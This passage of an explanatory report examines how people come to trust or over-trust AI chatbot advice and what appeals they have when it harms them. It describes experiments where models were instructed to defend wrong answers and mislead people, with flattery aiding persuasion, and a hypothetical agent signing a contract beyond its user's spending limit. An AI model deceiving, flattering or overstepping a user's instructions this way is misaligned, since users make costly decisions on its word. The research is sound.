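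The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But the people who checked less were no more accurate, so they may instead have taken the detailed display of doubt as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. The researchers also point out that models' estimates are often overconfident, which would limit the value of displaying them.

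People don't agree on what a confidence score means either. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One said that a very confident answer meant the AI had already "double-checked", so "I wouldn't need to do that."

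The same team, most of whom did the work at Meta, showed 5,151 US adults an example of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, maths or medicine. Confidence labels and source labels slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label. Participants only rated the chatbot and didn't act on its answers, but the result suggests that people give a provider little lasting credit for labelling a wrong answer "low confidence".

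### Source links

Links help only if people open them. In the Copilot experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of answers, but clicked on them for only about a third. Some had read only the titles, and one participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, almost everyone said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the AI's sources. One interviewee said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush.

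People can also miss a mistake in an answer that links to the correct source. In a small pilot, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Is That Clear?*) showed each of 21 people one answer that contradicted its source and one that broke a requirement in the user's request. Only one person spotted the contradiction, while six spotted the broken requirement. To find the contradiction, participants had to open the source and compare it with the answer.

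### Questions before or instead of answers

A chatbot can ask about missing facts before it recommends anything, which should reduce the loss of context that led to bad advice in the UK health trial. But Zheng and colleagues found that such questions also made people less careful. Their main experiment, which was unusually close to everyday life, had 180 people make decisions such as choosing earbuds, finding a flat or planning a group dinner. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences.

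Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a smart lock within a week might get a plan that took two weeks. The broken requirement was visible on the same screen. People could accept each recommendation or ask for changes.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations | 61% | 76% |
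| Accepted faulty recommendations | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations, whereas a warning that only lowers trust makes them less likely to accept either. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the recommendations now matched people's preferences, but the faulty ones still contained errors. People accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the error was in the part of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also felt better understood, though their general trust in the assistant did not change.

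Asking questions could still be worthwhile if it improves the advice. The researchers fixed the number of errors in advance, so they couldn't test whether it does. On these figures, asking questions would have to cut faulty recommendations by about a quarter to keep people from accepting more of them than they did without questions.

A more radical approach is to ask questions and give no advice. *Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks students one question at a time about what they have written, then sums up their reflections in their own words. The researchers call this Socratic dialogue and claim that it supports appropriate reliance.

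Their pilot can't support that claim. It had only four participants. The three who used the dialogue rated their experience at 1.50 on average, and the one who didn't rated it at 0, on a scale where higher is better. The researchers did not measure reliance, and the chatbot gave no advice that users could follow or reject. One student said, "It's a bot, but you're talking with someone...real". The researchers read this as a sign that users recognised the system's limits, but it could as easily be a sign that they didn't.

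A less strict version would help people decide without deciding for them. Cheng and colleagues, in their work on oracle requests, suggest that chatbots offer several interpretations or set out competing considerations. This suits a question about what a partner's puzzling text means better than one about a cancellation fee, which has a definite answer. It also has a commercial cost, because the people they tested preferred answers that decided for them.

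### Delays

Earlier research cited by Zheng and colleagues found that making people stop and think can reduce overreliance, but people tend to like it less. It also takes time. In the Copilot experiment, people spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions where the answer carried an impersonal hedge and 1.84 minutes on the others, a difference of about 23 seconds per question. For someone who asks five questions a day, that would add up to nearly 12 hours a year if every answer had the same effect.

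Pausing that long over a recipe would be silly. A pause makes more sense before sending an angry message, because the sender can't take it back and may see it differently in ten minutes. A delay helps most when the problem is haste. It adds no information, so it won't help a customer discover that a chatbot left out the cheapest contract.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' behaviour and occasionally revise them. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to be calibrated and open about its confidence.

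Under the *Model Spec*, models should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for a piece of code without wanting to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

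The calibration tests show how far the models are from what the companies say they want in these documents. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90% or more, it was wrong nearly one time in five, and OpenAI ranks confident wrong answers last. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to Anthropic's aim in one test, but *The Illusion of Certainty* found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not match it.

Whether models follow the rules on dependence is harder to test, because a model can't observe what a user would endorse on reflection. Users may not know this themselves, since most people in the chat-history study by Cheng and colleagues misjudged how they used AI.

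## Can people learn from experience when to trust an AI?

People can learn from experience when to trust an AI, but usually only if they find out quickly and clearly whether its advice was right. Experience could teach people what a warning fails to convey. For example, someone who has twice paid a fee that a chatbot said didn't exist already knows that it makes mistakes. Appeals also depend on experience, because people have to notice an error before they can appeal it.

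### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience when to trust an AI. In the first three, US psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend each time. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

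Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
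| 3: student was sure, and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: student was sure, and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When students received feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference to how often they followed the advice. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as often as one that had been right every time, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. The third experiment provides the stronger evidence because the researchers chose at random who received feedback, whereas they ran the first two experiments at different times.

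These students gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, so the 67% only looks like well-placed trust. They had correctly learned that the adviser was usually right, and that made them more likely to accept its first mistake. Similarly, a cook who has gotten 20 good recipes from a chatbot has reason to trust it somewhat, but has had no practice spotting a bad one.

Feedback also didn't fully protect students who were unsure of their own answer. After seeing the adviser get four answers wrong, 61% of them still switched to its fifth answer. The researchers would have expected about 40% to do so if they were guessing.

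Trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. In the first experiment, participants sided with the adviser that was always wrong in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Students in the second experiment got no feedback, and their trust did not decline in this way. All of them had read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. As in the UK trial, there was no comparison group without the warning, so its effect is unknown, but it did not make up for the missing feedback.

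### Noticing errors without learning from them

Students did resist some of the bad advice. In the second experiment, the adviser that was always right won 83% of disagreements over the first four questions, and the one that was always wrong won 53%. Students felt sure of their answers to these questions and could often resist a bad argument. But on the fifth question, where they were unsure, they followed both advisers equally.

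Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. For example, a cook might ignore a chatbot's clearly wrong instructions for boiling an egg, then ask it how long cooked chicken keeps.

People's confidence in an answer is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, though the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong.

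Even students who received feedback couldn't tell why the adviser was wrong. When it had always been wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had told it to mislead them. Similarly, a customer who discovers that a chatbot left out the cheapest phone contract wouldn't know whether the cause was an old price list or a commission. If they assume it was an honest mistake, they may correct the purchase and go on trusting the chatbot.

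### AI advisers and human ones

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people rely on a computer's advice too little (algorithm aversion) or too much (algorithm appreciation). Earlier experiments cited by Jones and colleagues found both, depending on the circumstances.

People often say they trust AI advisers less than human ones, but their responses to actual advice can differ. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which more than 2,600 people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping someone else. An LLM wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the supposed human adviser as more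 trustworthy, yet the advice swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an LLM.

People's aversion to an AI may also fade as they get used to it. Knowledge at Wharton reports a study in which people who at first resisted a chatbot's advice became more accepting after seeing the quality of its reasoning. Familiarity alone may have a similar effect, as in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues.

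In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were US adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, when people ended up agreeing with it in 83% of disagreements and with human advisers in 50%.

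A good record made only the AI clearly more persuasive. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were other participants, not experts or friends. The researchers had randomly assigned them answers to defend, and many seemed to lack the knowledge to defend them well. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile high. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor, or over a friend who knows their partner.

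### How far the results apply to ordinary use

These experiments may underestimate how well people can learn. Nobody earned anything for a right answer, most participants had little other reason to care about the questions, and everyone had only five short conversations in one sitting. The models were also instructed to defend an answer, so they may have argued for false claims more persistently than a chatbot that is wrong by mistake. And someone with a problem at home knows their own partner, whereas a student with a physics puzzle may know nothing useful.

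In other ways, the experiments made learning easier than it usually is. Feedback was immediate and always correct, and the worst adviser was wrong every time. Commercial chatbots are right much more often, so it takes longer to find out how reliable they are. Suppose one chatbot gives good advice 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. Someone who asks five questions, and learns for certain how each answer turned out, has a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes from the better chatbot and a 33% chance from the worse one. After five questions, many users of either chatbot would therefore have seen only good advice.

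An AI's track record can also go out of date. The researchers used GPT-5 in the fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Ordinary users face similar changes, and what they learned about one model may not hold for its replacement.

### Which everyday choices give feedback

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life is often late, hard to interpret or missing. The table shows how this applies to some everyday choices.

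| Choice | What the person finds out | What they can learn about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking from a recipe | Whether it works, the same evening | Whether its recipes are reliable |
| Asking about a cancellation fee | The real fee, from the contract or the bill | Whether it gets such facts right |
| Changing diet | A result after weeks or months, with several possible causes | Little, unless the effect is large |
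| Sending a message to a partner | The partner's reaction, but not how another message would have gone | Whether the message went badly wrong |
| Turning down a job | Almost nothing about how the job would have gone | Almost nothing |

Following an AI's recipe comes close to the conditions in which the students learned. The cook tastes the result, knows roughly what it should have been like and can try another recipe next week. But a bad dinner may be due to the cook or the oven rather than the recipe.

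The effects of a diet appear late and are hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Someone who gives up bread on a chatbot's advice and feels better after two months may also have started sleeping more, or the weather may have improved. If they feel no better, they can blame the advice or the weekends when they ignored it. By then they may have asked the chatbot dozens of other questions, which makes it harder to connect the result with the answer that caused it.

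Turning down a job gives the least feedback, because the person never finds out how it would have gone. If a chatbot advises against a new job and the person is happy in their old one, the advice will seem right, even though they might have been happier in the new job. People do find out what a job is like when they accept it, so they may learn more about a chatbot's encouraging advice than about its cautious advice.

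Feedback can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that they were right to snap at their partner, and a friend who has heard the same one-sided story agrees. The friend's opinion seems to confirm the advice, but the friend lacks the same information the chatbot did. The partner could give the other side, but by then the user may be less willing to listen.

People can create some feedback for themselves. Before asking a chatbot about a new phone contract, a customer could ask about their current one and check the answer against the paperwork. This tests only one kind of question, and the students' behaviour suggests that people may notice a mistake and still trust the next answer. But a wrong answer about a fee printed in the contract is hard to dismiss.

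### What people judge by instead

When people can't find out whether earlier advice was right, they tend to judge each new answer by how it looks. In their second study, Landes and colleagues had participants first interact with an LLM that gave either suitable advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Neither the quality of that advice nor how trustworthy participants had judged the LLM to be affected how much its later advice on everyday moral dilemmas swayed them.

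In the third study, the LLM supported its recommendations with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. The researchers cautiously suggest that absurd reasons made the advice less persuasive. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, similarly found that they accepted moral advice from ChatGPT no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser.

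Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and accept advice that seems good enough. This would protect them from obvious nonsense, but not from a slanted recommendation backed by sensible reasons.

Reasons can still affect which adviser people choose. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a questionnaire about values to create three AI advisers for each participant. The advisers gave recommendations on eight dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. The first appealed to the values the participant ranked higher and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

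People most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended against the option they favoured (40% of choices). The adviser that matched both their values and their decision got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people don't only want an AI that agrees with them. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire and didn't ask what they would do, so some people may have chosen an adviser that agreed with them. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the choices show whose reasoning appealed to people but not whose advice would have served them better.

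The preference faded when people had to pick an adviser for new tasks without seeing its recommendations. They also refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting one, but in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. At least in imagined situations, people therefore seem to give an AI less power than the appeal of its answers might suggest.

Friendliness and personal references also influence people, but not always in the expected direction. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 407 UK adults read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with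 praise and emojis. The researchers also varied whether it explained things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, 54–60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

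The scenario had no correct answer, so the people who switched did not necessarily decide badly. Every group heard the counterarguments from an AI after hearing the experts' case, so the experiment can't show that people would have listened less to a person making the same points. It does suggest that a provider can't prevent overreliance just by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, an AI that disagreed with someone was more likely to win them over if it flattered them in its first message. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common in conversations where the person was already leaning toward the AI's view.

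People may also judge advice by whether it matches what they expected. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports that trust in health advice depended more on how intuitive the advice seemed than on whether it came from a nurse or an AI. If so, people would tend to reject good advice that surprised them, though participants in the UK trial of personal advice did not.

Knowing more, or believing that one does, does not clearly protect people. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject resisted the AI's arguments about it no better than others, although those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking did somewhat better. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but were more likely to decide in line with its arguments.

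### Whether people check as they go

Checking an answer gives users feedback before they act on it. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned 28.7% of the answers they could have checked, but this varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such answers, users questioned about 71% or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more likely to be in this group (14.0%) than those that began with a writing task (5.2%). Feedback may be part of the reason, since users can see when code won't run but may not notice when an apology is badly worded.

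Questioning one answer didn't seem to make users much more watchful for the rest of the conversation. They were 24.6 percentage points more likely to dispute an answer if they had disputed the previous one than if they had accepted it. But a gap of 18.3 points remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of the difference came from some conversations containing more disputes overall. The other 6 points or so might reflect learning, or a continuing argument about the same answer.

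Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" can help, even though the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI gave up its answer in only one of the 1,467 conversations where it defended a right answer, but in 8% of those where it defended a wrong one. It was also more likely to give up a wrong answer if the participant had disagreed from the start.

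Ordinary users can't count on this signal. GPT-5 never gave in during its 702 conversations in the fourth experiment, even when it was wrong. These models were also instructed to hold their position, whereas a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may abandon a right answer under pressure.

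## What can a person appeal, and to whom?

What a person can appeal depends more on whose AI gave the advice than on how bad the advice was. If a seller's chatbot misleads a customer, the customer can ask the seller to correct the problem, and a tribunal can order the seller to do so. If ChatGPT or Claude gives the same wrong answer, the customer can complain to its developer, but the developer has no power over the purchase.

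Suppose a customer in the UK is choosing a phone contract and expects to move abroad in ten months. One contract costs £20 a month for 24 months, and another costs £24 a month and lets the customer leave at any time. The customer asks a chatbot what it would cost to leave the first contract early, and it says £30. In fact the phone company charges for all the remaining months, so leaving after ten months costs 14 × £20, or £280.

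| | Ten months of service | Exit fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month contract, as the chatbot described it | £200 | £30 | £230 |
| 24-month contract, in reality | £200 | £280 | £480 |
| Flexible contract | £240 | £0 | £240 |

On the chatbot's figures, the 24-month contract was £10 cheaper. In reality it cost £240 more.

### The first 14 days

People who buy services online in the UK or the EU can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whose AI made a mistake. If the service has already started at the customer's request, they may have to pay for the days they used, which here would be about £10 at most. The US has no general right of this kind for online purchases.

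UK phone companies must also give customers a written contract summary before they sign, including any charge for leaving early, so the customer has the correct fee in writing throughout the cancellation period. But someone who thinks they already know the fee has little reason to look it up, and it won't appear on a bill until they leave. The rest of the case assumes that the customer finds out after ten months, when it is too late to cancel for free.

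### A general chatbot gave the advice

The customer can go back to the chatbot and paste in the contract. It will probably apologise and give the correct fee, and it may draft a good complaint letter, but none of this changes the bill.

The customer can also click the thumbs-down button under the original answer. This tells the provider that the answer was bad and might help it improve a later model, but nobody reviews the customer's phone bill as a result.

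The provider's support team could refund a subscription or offer some money as goodwill, but the provider's terms give it little reason to do more. OpenAI tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a "sole source of truth" or a substitute for professional advice, and requires them to check that it is accurate and suitable before they use it. Users in much of the world also accept that they rely on output at their "sole risk", according to OpenAI terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

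Anthropic caps its total liability to a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, less than half of what the wrong answer cost the phone customer. Courts don't always enforce such terms in full, and in the UK an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. But the customer would still need a valid claim against the provider.

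Warnings may make it harder to win a claim over a false AI answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. The case concerned his reputation, and the journalist who received the answer soon realised that it was false. A court might rule differently if someone had believed bad advice and lost money.

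That leaves the phone company, which can waive the fee but doesn't have to. It never said that leaving would cost £30, and its written summary gave the right figure. An independent reviewer would probably find that it had charged the customer correctly. The customer can get a review from the phone company, but the mistake came from another company's chatbot, and that company can't change the contract. The customer therefore loses the £240 unless someone chooses to cover it.

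People can build customised versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls GPTs, and share them with others. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the builder is solely responsible, as far as OpenAI is concerned, for the material they put into a GPT and for the output based on it. A customer who consulted a "phone deals" GPT might therefore have to complain to its builder, who could be a hobbyist.

### The seller's own chatbot gave the advice

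The customer's position would be much stronger if the chatbot on the phone company's website had said £30. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in Canada.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because it didn't accept applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

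Moffatt spent months emailing Air Canada and sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 a human representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would help later customers but not Moffatt.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything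 on it. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, because customers have no reason to know which part of a website to believe.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The order came nearly 15 months after Moffatt first asked for the refund. The damages should have been C$20 higher. Moffatt's claim used the correct total for the two tickets, but Rivers mistakenly changed it to a figure C$10 too low, then made another C$10 error in calculating one of the reduced fares.

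The ruling carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a lawyers' mailing list, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it, but lost that point because it never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that showed the tribunal a clear term about its chatbot might do better.

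UK customers can make a similar claim. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. The phone company would then have to accept £30 instead of £280, saving the customer £250. If a court instead followed the principle in Moffatt's case and put the customer in the position they would have been in without the misstatement, the customer would get £240, the extra cost compared with the flexible contract.

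A warning could weaken the customer's case, because the Act also takes account of anything the trader said at the same time to qualify its statement. It is unclear whether "AI can make mistakes" would be enough to do this. Lack of proof is a more common obstacle. Moffatt had a screenshot, but many people close a website's chat window without saving anything. Even a customer who wins will have spent hours on the complaint and is unlikely to be compensated for that time.

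### An AI agent signed the contract

In the third version, the customer tells an AI agent to find and sign a phone contract that costs no more than £50 to leave. The agent signs the 24-month one. The customer's options depend on how the agent went wrong.

If the phone company's website misstated the fee and the agent relied on that figure, the customer should have much the same claim as in the previous version. The company could object that no human read the misstatement. That would be a poor defence for a business that sells to agents, but few courts have considered it yet.

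If the website was correct and the agent misread it, the customer is in roughly the same position as someone misinformed by a general chatbot, but has fewer chances to notice the mistake because the contract summary may have gone to the agent or to an inbox the agent manages. The 14 days still run from the date of the contract, even if the customer doesn't know the contract exists.

The customer could also argue that the AI agent had no authority to sign, because they had set a £50 limit. When a human agent exceeds instructions, the customer may still have to honour the contract if the seller had good reason to think the agent had authority. The customer can then try to recover the loss from the agent. An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the customer would have to seek compensation from its provider.

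Anthropic's terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf. In another version of the terms, users promise that they have whatever permissions the service needs to take those Actions. On their face, these terms treat a contract that Claude signs against instructions like one that the user signed by mistake. Consumer law may limit the user's responsibility, but someone would have to take the provider to court to find out.

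An agent has one practical advantage over a chatbot that only advises, which is that a customer who notices the problem within 14 days can tell the agent to cancel. After every purchase, a careful provider could have the agent send the customer the main terms in plain language and the last date to cancel, and neither sending this message nor cancelling would need a lawyer.

### Which channels are appeals

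Many of the channels open to the phone customer aren't appeals, because they don't lead to a review by someone who can change the outcome, though some still lead to redress.

| Channel | What it can do about the £280 fee | Is it an appeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging the AI in the chat | Correct the answer | No |
| Feedback button | Nothing | No |
| AI provider's support | Offer a subscription refund or goodwill payment | Only over the customer's dealings with the provider |
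| Phone company's staff | Waive or reduce the fee | Yes, if they have the authority |
| Cancelling within 14 days | Avoid the fee altogether, if the customer acts in time | No, because nobody reviews anything |
| Bank or card company | Return some payments | Yes, but only over the payment |
| Dispute scheme | Order the phone company to refund or waive the fee | Yes |
| Regulator | Usually nothing for one customer | Usually not |
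| Court or tribunal | Order a payment | Yes |

A handover from a chatbot to an employee is an appeal only if the employee can change the decision. An employee who can only read out the contract has no more power over a fee than the chatbot had. Customers often can't tell whether the employee they have reached can change anything.

Payment disputes cover fewer cases than people tend to expect. A bank may refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and a UK credit card company can share liability if the seller misled the customer. Neither helps if the customer agreed to the payments and the seller told the truth. If an agent paid with card details that the customer had given it, the bank may well count the payment as authorised even though the agent broke its instructions. Getting money back through the bank doesn't end the contract, so the phone company can still demand its fee.

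The dispute scheme is the closest thing to a proper appeals body in this case. UK phone companies must belong to one, and customers can use it for free if the company rejects their complaint or takes too long over it. If the customer accepts the scheme's decision, the company has to follow it. But the scheme only handles complaints about phone companies, so it has no power over an AI provider whose chatbot recommended one.

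Regulators mostly use complaints to decide what to investigate. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026) explains that complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission can inform its investigations but don't resolve the person's own case or bring them compensation. An investigation could still force a company to change its chatbot, which would help other customers more than the one who complained.

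Support teams and helplines may also be hard to reach. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 people about social media companies' moderation of their posts and accounts. Some companies had no review process, and many of the 230 people who appealed had trouble doing so, often because nobody had explained how to begin. Moderation is a company's decision about its users, so this is only an analogy for personal choices, but many people struggled to appeal even to companies that had the power to reverse their decisions.

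### Legal rights to challenge a decision

Several laws give people a right to challenge or understand automated decisions. They would help the phone customer in a different situation, such as if the company's software turned down their application.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. There are exceptions, for example where the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those cases the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on the article calls for the organisation to review its own decision but doesn't specify how. The UK loosened its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access)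 Act 2025, but kept the right to contest significant decisions.

A wrong answer about an exit fee doesn't fit Article 22, because the chatbot hasn't made a decision about the customer. An agent that signs a contract is a harder case, because signing has a legal effect, the software did it alone, and it may have used the customer's personal data to choose. Someone could therefore argue that the AI provider must offer human intervention. Even if that argument succeeded, the human would work for the AI provider and couldn't release the customer from a contract with the phone company.

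Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is weaker in one respect, because it gives people a right to an explanation but not to a review. When an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer can help them prepare an appeal, but they need another law or procedure to bring it.

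In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the preamble of the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. But Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets that as the general start date, and Article 86 isn't among the listed exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise notes that the amendments don't move the dates of obligations they don't specifically address.

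However, Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples from Annex III. Until the classification rules apply, the right to an explanation may be of little use. Even after that, it won't help someone who asks a chatbot about phone contracts, because no organisation has made a decision about that person.

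Colorado has come closest to including a full appeal in an AI law. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one, which covers automated decisions about access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary in *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The attorney general enforces the act, which gives individuals no new right to sue.

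The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines that review in unusually demanding terms. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and have the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence, understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not default to that output. The Air Canada representative who promised to update the chatbot may not have met this standard.

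Companies have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state adopted detailed rules on 19 November. The rules list factors for judging what is reasonable, such as the possible harm to the person and the cost of a review. A company that refuses a review must support its reasons with specific evidence.

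The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state can't enforce it yet. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general agreed not to enforce that act or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a temporary block.

California's privacy regulations are due to take effect in the same month. They let consumers opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Colorado gives people the human review but no way to opt out beforehand.

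### Does the law leave advice out?

These laws support the view that appeal rights mostly apply to decisions made about a person. Colorado's act makes this distinction explicit by excluding product recommendations. It also excludes chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, provided that nobody markets or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output for them. OpenAI's terms already forbid using output about a person to make credit, employment, housing or insurance decisions about them, which would probably help ChatGPT meet the usage-policy condition.

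Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in 2026. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists its main duties. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, protect teenagers, prepare for conversations about suicide, and not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The list includes disclosure but no right to have advice reviewed, although Colorado legislators gave human review the same year to people whom software makes decisions about.

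But consumer law often protects people who chose to follow advice, so the distinction isn't clear-cut. Moffatt chose to buy the tickets and still won. UK customers of a regulated financial adviser can complain about bad advice to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the adviser to pay compensation even though the customer made the investment. In both cases the person can appeal because the adviser owed them a duty, either as the seller or as a professional held to a legal standard. The provider of a general chatbot is usually neither, and it writes its terms to avoid taking on those roles.

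One reason to treat advice differently from a decision, such as a refused application, is that the person can reject it. Another is that a reviewer would have to work out what the user told the chatbot, what they would have done without it, and whether the advice was bad or merely unlucky. This is fairly easy for the exit fee, because the contract gives the right figure. It would be close to impossible for a message to a partner, which few people would want a stranger to review anyway.

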